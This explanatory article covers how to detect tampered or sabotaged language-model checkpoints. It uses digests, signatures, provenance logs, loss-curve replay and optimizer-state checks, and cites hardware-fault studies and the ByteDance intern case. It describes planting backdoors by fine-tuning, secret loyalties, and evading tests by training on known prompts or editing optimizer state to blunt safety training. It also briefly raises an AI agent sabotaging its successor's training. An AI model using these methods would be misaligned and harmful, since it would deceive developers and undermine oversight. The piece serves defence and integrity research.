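# Behavioral regression testing as a check on tampered model checkpoints

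## What a checkpoint holds and how it can be altered

Behavioral regression testing of a language model means running a saved copy of the model on a fixed set of inputs and comparing the results with those from before a possible change. Developers mostly use it to check whether their own update has made a model worse. A team that suspects tampering can also use it, by measuring how well the saved copy predicts text and how it scores on standard tests, then comparing both with earlier results. How much the comparison can reveal depends on what the saved copy contains and how the tamperer altered it.

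### Weights, tokens and loss

A language model is a neural network that uses a long series of arithmetic operations to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The numbers it computes with, mostly as multipliers, are its weights. A small modern model has a few billion of them. Training sets their values by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in many small steps, each meant to make the model slightly better at predicting text.

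The text enters as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures how good these forecasts are. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct token)

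Here N is the number of tokens, and the loss is in nats because the logarithm is natural. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69 nats. At a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

A model can partly memorise its training text, which makes its loss on that text look better than it should. Developers therefore keep some text out of training and use it only for measurement. The loss on this held-out text, often called validation loss, is the usual gauge of how a training run is going.

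A checkpoint is a saved state of the model. It always holds the weights. During training it normally also holds the position in the data and the state of the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight at each step. Common optimizers keep running averages of past updates for each weight, and training does not resume smoothly without them. At two bytes per weight, the weights of a 7-billion-weight model fill about 14 gigabytes, and the optimizer state can take several times that much space.

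Developers save checkpoints because large training runs last for weeks or months on thousands of processors, some of which will fail. When a failure stops the run, the team loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. Checkpoints also let a team return to an earlier state when the loss suddenly climbs, compare the model at different stages, and start further training from a finished model.

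Anyone who can write to the storage where a checkpoint is kept can change it. The altered file can keep its name, size and layout, and it will probably load without an error, since almost any number is a legal value for a weight. An engineer cannot find the change by reading through the weights, because a single weight has no meaning that a person could look up. If the team stored a digest, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the file, before the change, they can use it to detect that the file was altered, but somebody has to run the model to find out what the change does.

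### From software tests to model tests

In ordinary software, a regression test repeats an old check after the code has changed. Suppose a payroll program should compute a tax of 2,400 on an income of 20,000. A programmer records both numbers in a test that runs automatically after every edit. If the program returns 2,399, the test fails and the programmer searches the latest edit for the cause.

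Much less of this works for a language model. Nobody has written down the right reply to most prompts, because the model's behaviour came from training data rather than instructions. The tester has to use the model's own earlier behaviour as the standard, such as its loss on a certain text or its answers to a certain set of questions.

A model's behaviour can also vary when no one has tampered with the checkpoint. Many systems draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Even with the randomness switched off, a different chip or batch size can change how the arithmetic is rounded, which is sometimes enough to change an answer when two options are nearly tied. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence of tampering. The tester compares averages over thousands of tokens or questions, and should decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a failure.

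Models also lack a good way to measure test coverage, and this loss matters more for tampering. Programmers can measure which lines of code their tests have run, and so find the parts that no test has touched. A single sentence passes through a large share of a model's weights, but it shows only how the model responds to that sentence, and no test suite could include every sentence a user might type.

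### Broad damage and targeted change

Broad damage is an alteration that makes a model worse on most inputs. For example, suppose an intruder adds a random number to every weight in a checkpoint. If the numbers are large enough, the model gets worse at French, arithmetic and Python.

The intruder could train the model a little further on a mix of ordinary examples and examples in which any code written for one particular company contains a security hole. The company's programmers would then get vulnerable code, while everyone else would get the same assistant as before. This is a targeted change, meant to alter behaviour only on a chosen, narrow set of inputs. It is also a backdoor, because the misbehaviour appears only when a trigger is present, in this case the company's name.

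A tester can find broad damage without a theory of the attack, because almost any text will reveal it if the damage is large enough. To see a targeted change directly, the tester has to try the inputs the intruder targeted, and usually can't know which those are. Real alterations can fall between these two cases. Training a backdoor into a model may also shift unrelated behaviour slightly, and added noise may be too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation.

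The policy report *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as a system's freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise its behaviour. It divides attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion, according to the attacker's purpose. In sabotage, the attacker reduces the model's capability by making it less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation, or wasteful of computing power. In subversion, the attacker plants behaviour that leads the model itself to advance the attacker's interests.

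They describe three degrees of subversion. The mildest is a systematic political bias, which they consider easy to find because it appears whenever someone asks about politics. Backdoors are harder to find, since they can stay inactive during an evaluation and activate only in use. The most serious is a "sophisticated secret loyalty", in which a model schemes for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They think current models lack the abilities for this but may soon acquire them.

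How well a behavioural test can detect an alteration depends on how many inputs the alteration affects and how strongly, whatever the attacker wanted. Sabotage usually does broad damage, while subversion usually makes a targeted change, and Banerjee and Aarne expect performance monitoring and capability benchmarks to catch sabotage fairly easily. But an attacker could sabotage a model narrowly, for instance by ruining its skill at one kind of engineering problem and leaving the rest alone. Subversion can also be broad, as with a political slant that affects a great many inputs. A model that has only become slower or more expensive to run might show no change in loss.

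### The claim about noise

Banerjee and Aarne rank tampering with a saved checkpoint fairly low among their worries. They consider attacks through the training data most important. An outsider can plant malicious text on public websites and hope that a developer collects it. For example, they say that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories from which the model DeepSeek R1 learned a way around its own safety guardrails. An insider can make more precise changes to the smaller, mostly private datasets that developers use in the later stages of training. Neither attack alters a checkpoint after the developer has saved it. The authentic file already contains the bad behaviour, so comparing it with an exact copy will find nothing wrong.

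Insiders are also the people best placed to change the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. They note that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to weights and training pipelines, and that their actions are less visible than an executive's. They also consider an AI agent with its own goals that works on training its successor, though they think current models probably could not carry out such an attack.

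They worry less about direct changes because they think these are easy to detect. They discuss two crude methods. One is unstructured pruning, in which the attacker sets individual weights to zero, leaving zeros that anyone can find in the file. The other is adding random noise to the weights. They write that this causes sharp increases in loss that are "immediately apparent when compared against logged checkpoints and their associated loss curves". Developers routinely save checkpoints during training and record the validation loss at each one, so a sudden increase should stand out.

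This claim can be tested by measurement. It assumes that any noise worth adding will raise the loss by more than the loss normally varies, that the developer has a log to compare with, and that the attacker has not edited the log along with the weights. Banerjee and Aarne give no figure for the amount of noise or the size of the rise.

They make an exception for what they call a model swap, where the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the genuine weights with that model's weights. They recommend checksums and signed checkpoints against this attack, and do not rely on the loss curve.

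### The ByteDance case

One widely reported case of an insider interfering with model training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, a message spread through WeChat groups. According to Wu's report for the news site TechNode, the message claimed that an intern at a leading technology company had inserted destructive code to make training results unreliable, and that the attack had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars.

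ByteDance confirmed part of this. In a statement on its own news platform, which Futurism quoted in English, the company said that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with the training tasks of a research project in its commercial technology team. It had dismissed him in August. According to *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024), ByteDance denied that the interference had affected its commercial projects, online business or large models, and called the figures for processors and money seriously exaggerated. The article's full headline states $10 million in damages as fact, but the text attributes the sum to social media posts.

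A ByteDance notice of 5 November dated the tampering to June and July and blamed the intern's frustration over how the team shared out its resources, according to Xu's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (2024). The notice also claimed that the tampering had caused a significant waste of resources, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, which reported that the intern had repeatedly denied any wrongdoing. ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November. Legal experts cited in TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) thought the sum consistent with the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. The sum is far below the rumoured figure, but more than a trivial disruption would cost.

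How he allegedly did it is less certain. Wu cites a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern exploited a vulnerability connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to put destructive code into the team's shared models. Training reportedly became unstable and fell short of expectations, and the engineers who investigated could not determine the cause. If Jiemian is right, the team saw the effects of the sabotage but could not distinguish them from those of an ordinary fault.

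The most serious allegations come from an unsigned open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, which objects to a prize won by a paper by the intern. It alleges five months of sabotage, compared with two in the company's notice. According to the letter, he changed the random seeds, the optimizer and the data loading in colleagues' training software, in places that their version-control system did not track. It also alleges that he hid login backdoors in checkpoints. That is technically possible, because some checkpoint formats can run code when loaded. A test of the model's predictions could miss such code if the weights were intact. The letter also accuses him of modifying colleagues' trained weights so that nobody could reproduce their results.

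Only this last accusation involves altering a finished model's weights, and press accounts of ByteDance's statements do not confirm it. The company did confirm interference with training tasks, which poses a different problem for a tester. Sabotaged training software saves poor weights to the checkpoint without anyone editing the file afterward, and the log records the poor loss that goes with them, so the file and the log agree.

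## Choosing what to compare the suspect checkpoint with

A tester cannot find this kind of sabotage in the training log, but might notice the damage by comparing the model with a similar one that the team trained before the sabotage began. Every test of a checkpoint compares it with something, called the reference, and the choice of reference limits what the tester can find.

A team may have up to five references, listed here from strongest to weakest.

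| Reference | What the tester can find | What the tester must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted digest | Any change to the file, down to one bit, but not its size or effect | The weights were sound when the team took the digest, nobody has replaced the digest, and nobody has converted the file since |
| Trusted copy of the weights | Which weights changed and by how much, and any difference in behaviour on inputs the tester tries | The copy predates the tampering, and the intruder could not reach it |
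| Recorded outputs on fixed inputs | Changed behaviour on those inputs | The records are genuine, the intruder did not prepare for those inputs, and the test setup closely matches the original one |
| Logged scores | Changes in average performance that exceed normal variation | The log is genuine, and the tester can repeat the measurement in the same way |
| Forecast of performance | Large departures from the expected performance | The forecasting method suits this model, and the earlier results behind it were sound |

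### Digests and trusted copies

A program makes a digest by passing the whole file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns input of any length into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 digest. If a team recorded a checkpoint's digest in March and gets the same value in June, the file still holds the weights it held in March. No behavioural test can establish this, because a model that gives the same answers to a million prompts may still have different weights.

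Checking ordinary software against a published digest is simple, but people can go a long time without doing it. In 2021 an intruder altered a script that Codecov, a company whose tools measure test coverage, distributed to its customers. According to CISA's *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021), the alteration began on 31 January and Codecov discovered it on 1 April. Codecov learned of it from a customer who had computed the script's SHA-256 digest and was the first to report that it differed from the one on GitHub.

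Banerjee and Aarne recommend digests mainly as a defence against model swaps. In a separate post, Banerjee explains that an intruder who replaces the weights on the deployment servers bypasses every defence the developer built around its training data. Behavioural tests may not help much either, because a carefully trained replacement can have an ordinary loss and good benchmark scores, although it cannot have the original's digest. Since a swap can happen at any time after release, Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep checking the models they serve against reference digests, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

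A digest mismatch shows only that the file has changed. One corrupted bit and an entirely different model both produce a wrong digest, so the tester needs something else to find out what happened.

A trusted copy is the best thing to have at that point. It is in principle more useful than a digest, since the tester can compute the digest from it, but it ranks second because it is much harder to store and protect. A copy takes up many gigabytes, while a SHA-256 digest takes up 32 bytes. With a copy, the tester can subtract one set of weights from the other to see which weights changed. They can also run both models on any input, including prompts they thought of only after becoming suspicious, which the intruder had no chance to prepare for.

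### Recorded outputs, scores and forecasts

A team without a trusted copy may have kept some of the model's earlier outputs, such as its answers to a few hundred prompts or the probabilities it gave to the tokens of a fixed text. The tester can repeat those inputs and look for differences, but learns little about how the model responds to other inputs. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) trained Phi-2 to print a short marker in response to a trigger. This took less than six minutes and changed about 5,600 of the model's 2.78 billion weights, or 0.0002%. On eight fixed prompts, the altered model still ranked the same token first at every position Tanveer checked, although comparing its digest with the original's would have exposed the change immediately.

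Eight prompts are very few, and a larger set would give the tester a better chance of detecting tampering. But an intruder who knows the set can train the model to give its old answers to those prompts, so the team should keep at least some of them secret.

Logged scores hold less detail. A validation loss of 2.10 or a benchmark result of 71% sums up thousands of separate predictions, and some can get worse while others improve. To compare a new score with an old one, the tester also needs the same text or questions, the same tokenizer and the same scoring rules. Conveniently, most developers already record these scores, but Banerjee suspects that some move so fast that they never compare them with the current model's.

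Sometimes no earlier measurement exists, for instance when the suspect checkpoint is the first that a team has examined from a new run. The team can then forecast the loss from smaller models or the earlier part of the run. A loss far above the forecast deserves investigation, but the forecast may be wrong.

### When a matching digest is not enough

A matching digest rules out only changes made after the team took the digest. The digest will still match if an insider altered the weights beforehand or if the model learned its bad behaviour from poisoned data. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, therefore advises developers to record and sign digests as early as possible. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes a claim made at the end of training from the same claim made at publication, because a malicious or compromised insider could tamper with the model in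 between. To check for tampering before the digest was taken, the tester has to rely on the model's behaviour or on an earlier checkpoint with its own digest.

Digests can also differ without tampering, because legitimate conversions change the file. Developers often quantize a finished model, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a 14-gigabyte file to about 3.5 gigabytes and changes nearly every byte. Converting a model to another file format also changes the digest, even if every weight keeps its value.

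If the team still has the authentic original and the conversion program always gives the same output for the same input, they can convert the original again and compare digests. Otherwise they have to compare behaviour and allow for some loss of quality from the conversion. An intruder's tampering could go unnoticed if its effects fall within that allowance. To prevent this, CoSAI proposes that developers sign each quantized, fine-tuned or otherwise derived version separately, so that users have a digest for the file they run.

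### Signatures and provenance records

Many projects publish a digest in a text file next to the model. An intruder who can replace the model can usually replace the text file too, so that the new digest matches the tampered model. Tanveer points out that a digest is only as reliable as the method used to confirm its source.

Digital signatures provide that confirmation. The developer signs the digest with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. An intruder can still overwrite the digest, but cannot produce a valid signature for the new one without the private key or access to the signing system.

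A model usually consists of several files, including its weights, configuration and tokenizer, and an intruder could change its behaviour by editing any of them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a signature format that covers these files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of every file with its digest, and a signature over the whole list. The signature is in a separate file, so developers do not have to repackage the model. To verify a model, the user checks the signature, recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the list.

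A thief who steals a private key can sign malicious models with it. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces this risk by issuing certificates that expire quickly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, which the company can monitor for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name. The log cannot prevent this, and the company will detect it only if somebody checks the log.

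Some publishers already sign their models routinely. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. CoSAI also advises users to verify a model just before loading it into memory, as well as after downloading it, because an intruder might replace the file in between.

A provenance record is a signed account of how the developer made the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that it include the identity and digests of the training data, the code version, the software environment, the main training settings and the hardware. It would also hold digests of the output files and a checksum of the training logs. The checksum matters for behavioural testing because, if an intruder later edits the logged losses to match a damaged model, the logs will no longer match it.

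The training system can make such a record automatically. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that records and signs digests during training, and lets a verifier upload a dataset, model or results file to check whether it matches them. Developers can also sign test results. CoSAI gives the example of a signed claim that a model achieved a certain score on a certain benchmark. A later tester can try to reproduce that score with some confidence that the original figure is genuine.

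CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can also sign a model in good faith without knowing that it contains a backdoor.

### A run still in progress

Banerjee and Aarne note that there is no stable digest to check against during training, because the weights change at every step. A saved checkpoint, however, is an ordinary file, and the team can take its digest as soon as it is written. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes computing the digest on the graphics processor and storing a signature with each save. That would protect the file after the save, but would not reveal whether someone had interfered with the weights before it.

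Repeating the whole run will not settle the matter either. According to *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end with different, equally valid weights. But a short stretch of training, restarted from a saved state with the same data in the same order, gives the same result apart from small rounding differences. *SciCheck* uses this to check a run in segments. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), the trainer records a digest covering the checkpoints on a ledger that nobody can change unnoticed. A verifier then picks segments at random, reruns them and compares the final weights.

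If a fraction s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

If a tenth of the segments are fabricated, 20 checks have about an 88% chance of catching at least one. If the trainer has fabricated only one segment in a thousand, the guaranteed chance is only about 2%. The method is therefore better at detecting extensive fraud than a single brief intervention. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, far smaller than a modern language model.

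Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, worked at a more realistic scale. Their system records every training step in a signed chain that the trainer can only add to. Each entry contains compact fingerprints of the data used and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. The fingerprints after one step should match those before the next, so an edit made between steps should break the chain. The system also reruns a random sample of steps to check that the training procedure was followed. For a model with 2 billion weights, training with this system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

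Both groups designed their systems to catch a dishonest trainer, but the records could also help a team that suspects an intruder. Liu and Sharma's practical version depends on an obfuscated program that runs beside the training job and signs the record, and they assume the trainer cannot forge or alter it. Without such a record, a team with a run in progress has to rely mostly on the loss curve and tests of each saved checkpoint.

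### Guarding the references and the test machine

An intruder who can edit both the checkpoint and the reference can make them agree. The team should assume that anyone able to write to the model's storage could also have changed anything else stored there, including digests, backup copies, recorded outputs and training logs. A reference helps only if the intruder could not alter it between the tampering and the test.

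NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with cyber agencies in the United States and four allied countries, recommends archiving digests and encrypted copies of every release in a tamper-proof location. It suggests storing the digests or encryption keys in a secure vault or hardware security module to keep the keys separate from the encrypted model. It also calls for two-person control over access to the weights and for backup storage that prevents changes to logs. Tamper-proof storage also suits recorded outputs and scores.

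The machine that runs the tests needs the same protection. An intruder who controls it could make the hashing program print the expected digest, or load a clean copy of the model whenever a test begins. Banerjee cites Stuxnet as a precedent, malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. To avoid this, the team can set up a fresh machine from trusted software, run by an administrator who has no access to the training system, and give it read-only access to the suspect file. They should also confirm that the servers load that same file.

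Loading a checkpoint can run hidden code, so the tester should compute the digest first, which only requires reading the file. The tester should then load the model on an isolated machine with no connection to where the team keeps its references.

The tests are worth running on two other models before the suspect one. A trusted older checkpoint should reproduce its recorded scores, and if it doesn't, something in the setup has probably changed. A copy that the tester has deliberately damaged should fail. If it passes, the tests are too weak to detect damage of that size, or someone has interfered with the machine.

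## Reading the loss curve

Once the trusted checkpoint has passed and the damaged copy has failed, the tester can load the suspect checkpoint and compare it with the training log. Banerjee and Aarne rely on this comparison when they call random noise easy to detect. Most developers log the loss at every step, and many also log the gradient norm, which measures how strongly each batch of text pushes on the weights. If both were logged, the tester can rerun a short stretch of training and check whether the results match the log.

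### Replaying the next batches

In one training step, the software runs the model on a batch of texts, measures the loss and computes the gradient. The gradient has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust the weights, and the next step begins with a new batch.

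Suppose a team saved a checkpoint after step 40,000 and continued training. The log has a loss for step 40,001, which the software computed with exactly the weights in that checkpoint. The tester loads the checkpoint with its optimizer state, feeds in the same batch and compares the loss and gradient norm with the log. They then continue training on the following batches, in their original order, for perhaps 50 steps.

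The first step tests only the weights, because the software computes both numbers before the optimizer changes anything. Later steps also depend on the optimizer state.

A replay can detect much smaller changes than inspecting the curve can. Some batches contain harder text than others, so the loss may jump by several hundredths of a nat from one step to the next in a healthy run. An edit that raised the loss by 0.01 would not be visible among those jumps. In a replay, both versions of the model are run on the same text, so the 0.01 difference shows up directly.

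How close the match should be depends on the setup. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check its training software. In a repeat of an uninterrupted run of one model, the loss differed by at most 0.02%, or 0.0004 nats on a loss of 2. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) requires an exact match. After every update to its training software, it runs 50 steps with all randomness fixed and checks that the loss, gradient norm and peak memory use equal their earlier values. Argonne is looking for accidental changes, but the same test works on a suspect checkpoint.

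An exact match is easy to lose. Argonne fixes the software versions, tokenizer, data files and starting weights, and warns that collecting the same web data again can break the match. It also merged outside changes into its software 46 times in seven weeks, any of which could have altered the random numbers. A tester who can't recreate the original setup exactly should replay a trusted checkpoint several times and use the spread of the results as the tolerance.

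The tester should compare the values of the loss, because a falling loss is only weak evidence that a checkpoint is intact. In one of Wen and colleagues' cases, the software loaded the model gpt-oss-20b with some of its matrices transposed. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. That is worse than uniform guessing over 200,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 12.2. Yet the loss fell as training continued, and the run passed a check that tested only whether training was stable.

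A loss below the logged value is also a mismatch. At step 40,000 the model had not yet trained on the batches that came next. If the suspect checkpoint predicts those batches better than the original did, someone may have trained it on them to pass this test, or it may be a later checkpoint under the wrong name.

The log has no batches after the last checkpoint of a run, so the tester can instead start from the checkpoint before it, rerun training to the end and compare the resulting weights with those saved in the last checkpoint.

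### Forecasts for a run in progress

A team watching a run in progress has no earlier result for the next step, only a forecast. To make one from the earlier part of the run, they can fit a curve such as

L(D) = E + B/D^β

Here D is the number of tokens the model has trained on, E is the level the loss falls towards, and B and β are constants the team fits to the data.

The forecast can be wrong by more than the damage the team hopes to find. Suppose it is accurate to within 1%, which is 0.02 nats on a loss of 2. If an intruder's interference adds 0.001 nats a day, the loss will take 20 days to leave the expected range. If the team refits the curve every week, the loss may never leave that range, because each new forecast will be based partly on the damaged losses.

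A training run damaged by calculation errors can look ordinary. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained small models and deliberately introduced such errors about once every 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, a model with 60 million weights had a loss of 3.61, compared with 3.50 without the errors. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, the loss was 3.34 instead of 3.26. The clean runs had reached the damaged runs' final losses some 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Apart from any bumps in the curve, a team without a clean run for comparison would have seen a model learning a little slowly, and would have needed a loss forecast accurate to about 3% to notice the damage.

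Sudden damage is easier to see if it exceeds the normal variation between batches. To catch smaller changes, the team can rerun parts of the training between saved checkpoints, as Nguyen and colleagues do in *SciCheck*. Rerunning 1% of the steps adds about 1% to the computing bill.

### Changes to the optimizer state

Besides the optimizer state, a training checkpoint may hold a second, more precise copy of the weights. BLOOM, a language model trained in 2022, has 176 billion weights. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that a full checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes, of which the working weights filled only 329 gigabytes.

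An intruder can alter the optimizer state without changing any working weights. The model's answers, perplexity and benchmark scores then stay the same, because none of them depends on the optimizer state. The change takes effect only when someone resumes training.

AdamW, the optimizer in many of these studies, keeps two running averages for each weight. With g for the gradient and w for the weight, each step does the following, apart from a correction that matters mainly early in training:

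m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η(m/(√v + ε) + λw)

The first average, m, tracks the gradient's recent direction, and v tracks its recent squared size. The learning rate η sets the overall step size, λ slowly shrinks the weights, and ε prevents division by zero. The optimizer divides by the square root of v, so if an intruder multiplies a weight's v by a million, the gradient's effect on that weight becomes about a thousand times smaller and the weight almost stops learning.

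How long this lasts depends on β₂. The inflated v takes about 13,800 steps to shrink by a factor of a million when β₂ is 0.999, the value Altenbernd and colleagues used, but only about 270 when it is 0.95. An infinite v never shrinks. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this by accident when they switched off gradient clipping, a safeguard that scales down very large gradients. One corrupted gradient made v infinite, and training stalled.

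Wen and colleagues measured the effect of a much smaller error. When they resumed training GLM-5.3-Flash, the software did not restore the AdamW optimizer's step count. AdamW uses this count to correct its running averages while they are new, so it corrected the old averages as if they were new. The loss then differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7%, compared with 0.02% between repeated runs. The researchers found five faults that made a resumed run differ from its checkpoint, for example in its learning-rate schedule or position in the data, and none produced an error message.

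These were accidents, and an intruder could choose a smaller or more selective change. They could slow learning only in the weights that a planned round of safety training would change most, although finding those weights would take some work. Some training runs also keep two copies of the weights, a precise one and a working one. The optimizer usually updates the precise copy and rounds it to get the working copy, so an intruder could edit only the precise copy and the change might reach the working weights after a single step.

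Even a change to the weights can pass the first step of a replay. If an intruder doubles one set of weights and halves another that multiplies it, the model may compute the same function. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) found that models edited this way train differently afterwards. When the experimenters adjusted AdamW's averages to fit the edited weights, a perplexity gap of about 0.06 remained.

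For these reasons the tester should continue the replay past the first step. They can also examine the optimizer state directly. Every v should be finite and non-negative, and it should roughly agree with the squared gradients from a few replayed batches. Wen and colleagues use a stricter test for accidental errors, comparing the loaded state bit by bit with the state at the moment of saving. A team that trusts the weights but no longer trusts the optimizer state can discard the averages and start new ones, though this disturbs training for a while.

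### Faulty hardware as a natural experiment

Processors sometimes give a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google estimated that it affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two, and Meta attributed six training interruptions in 54 days to it. These faults make a useful natural experiment because they change a model's weights without anyone planning it.

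Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 faulty nodes from a cloud provider. These nodes, each a server with several processors, had failed the provider's tests. The researchers paired each one with a healthy node and trained the same model on both, with the same data and a fixed order of calculation. All the healthy nodes gave identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the fault.

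The first experiment compared intermediate results inside the model. On the worst node, about 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. On most nodes the share was far below one in 10,000, and a few nodes showed no errors in this experiment. Individual values could be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

They then measured the effect on the gradient in each training step. After every step, they copied the correct weights onto the faulty node so errors could not build up. At worst, the gradient error on any node was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

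In their third experiment, Ma and colleagues trained a model with about 8 billion weights from scratch and let the errors build up over 2,500 steps. The loss on every faulty node stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy node, while the weights steadily drifted away from the healthy node's. One node made no errors until about step 450, after which its weights also began to drift quickly. The weights drifted at a similar speed on most nodes, although some nodes made far more errors than others. The researchers think an error only pushes training onto a slightly different path, and ordinary training then increases the difference between the two models.

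They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models did about as well as those from the healthy node. On a reading test called CosmosQA, the healthy node's model scored 90.8% and 14 of the 15 others scored between 89.7% and 90.8%. Those models gave different answers from the healthy node's model on up to 6.2% of questions, slightly less than the 6.7% that came from shuffling the training data differently. On ScienceQA, one faulty node changed 21.5% of the answers, while shuffling changed 14.6%, though accuracy did not suffer.

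The fifteenth model scored zero on CosmosQA. Its loss had spiked near the end of fine-tuning, too late for the model to recover. Guessing among four options would have scored about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The node that produced it also produced a model that scored zero on RACE, another reading test. On two other nodes, the loss spiked in the middle of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, and both models recovered to 90.3%.

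When the loss curve looked normal, the drift was often harmless, and the worst damage was visible in the curve. But the experiment was short for pretraining, and a fault that had no visible effect in 2,500 steps might have one later.

### Planted errors and their effect on the loss

Ma and colleagues could not choose where their errors occurred, but in two studies from 2026, researchers planted the errors themselves. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. Most of their tests used the model with 60 million weights, trained for 1,000 steps. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues flipped bits in the outputs of different parts of the model, or in the corresponding gradients. In their main test, they resumed training from a common checkpoint and planted errors 813 times over about 800 steps.

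| Study | Planted error | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues | None | 4.30 |
| | In every step | 7.38 |
| | In one step out of 10 | 4.77 |
| | In one step out of 100 | 4.33 |
| | In one step out of 1,000 | 4.30 |
| | Once, lasting 9 steps | 4.35 |
| | Once, lasting 1 step | 4.30 |
| Xia and colleagues | 10 values each time, Llama 3.2-1B | 0.017 above the clean run |
| | 10 values each time, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.023 above the clean run |
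| | 100,000 values each time, either model | Training broke down |

The loss in Altenbernd and colleagues' clean runs varied by about 0.006, so the rarest and shortest errors they tested were not visible in it. Flipping a number's sign or one of its digits had no measurable effect on the loss, while flipping a high bit of the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale, could raise the loss or make the calculation fail. In the tests where they varied the bit and the calculation it belonged to, the final weights differed from the clean run's even when the loss did not.

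The gradient norm was sometimes a better signal. It normally stayed near 2, but some errors in the gradient calculation pushed it to between 100 and 10^19. This is visible only if the software logs the norm before clipping, because clipping in these runs reduced every norm above 1 to 1. Errors in the model's predictions had much less effect on the gradient norm and usually caused at most brief spikes in the loss.

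Xia and colleagues found that the size of a spike in the loss predicted lasting damage poorly. Errors in many parts of the model caused a large spike that faded as training went on. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, barely changed the loss at first but left it highest at the end.

A small offset in the loss can also hide many changed predictions. With 10 wrong values each time, Llama 3.2-1B's final loss was only 0.017 nats above the clean run's, but its most likely next token differed from the clean model's in about 6% of cases. With Xia and colleagues' protection against errors switched on, it differed in about 1%. In two other small models, repeated clean runs ended within 0.0005 nats of each other, so a replay could detect an offset of 0.017 nats, but few forecasts would be precise enough.

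The most reliable remedy in these studies is also a kind of replay. Ma and colleagues added checksums to the model's matrix multiplications, but the checksums missed the errors on most of the faulty nodes. They suggest that repeating the calculation may be the best solution. Altenbernd and colleagues repeated a step whenever the size of the weight update changed abruptly. This brought the final loss back to the level of a clean run and slowed training by about 1%.

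A faulty processor makes its errors during the run, so the log records their effects. An intruder can edit the checkpoint after the log is complete, and a replay will then disagree with the log if the edit affects the loss on the replayed batches. The intruder can also look for an edit that leaves the loss unchanged. If accidental faults can change the weights without changing the loss, someone trying to do so should manage it more easily. Evidence that accidental drift is harmless does not apply to tampering, because random errors are unlikely to add up to a backdoor, whereas an intruder starts with the behaviour they want.

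### Silent errors in the training software

Bugs can have the same effect as faulty processors. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how a bug damaged BLOOM. The model was too large for one processor, so its developers split most layers across several. Each processor kept a full copy of the small normalization layers. These copies should have stayed identical, but the bug applied gradient clipping to only one of them, so they slowly became different.

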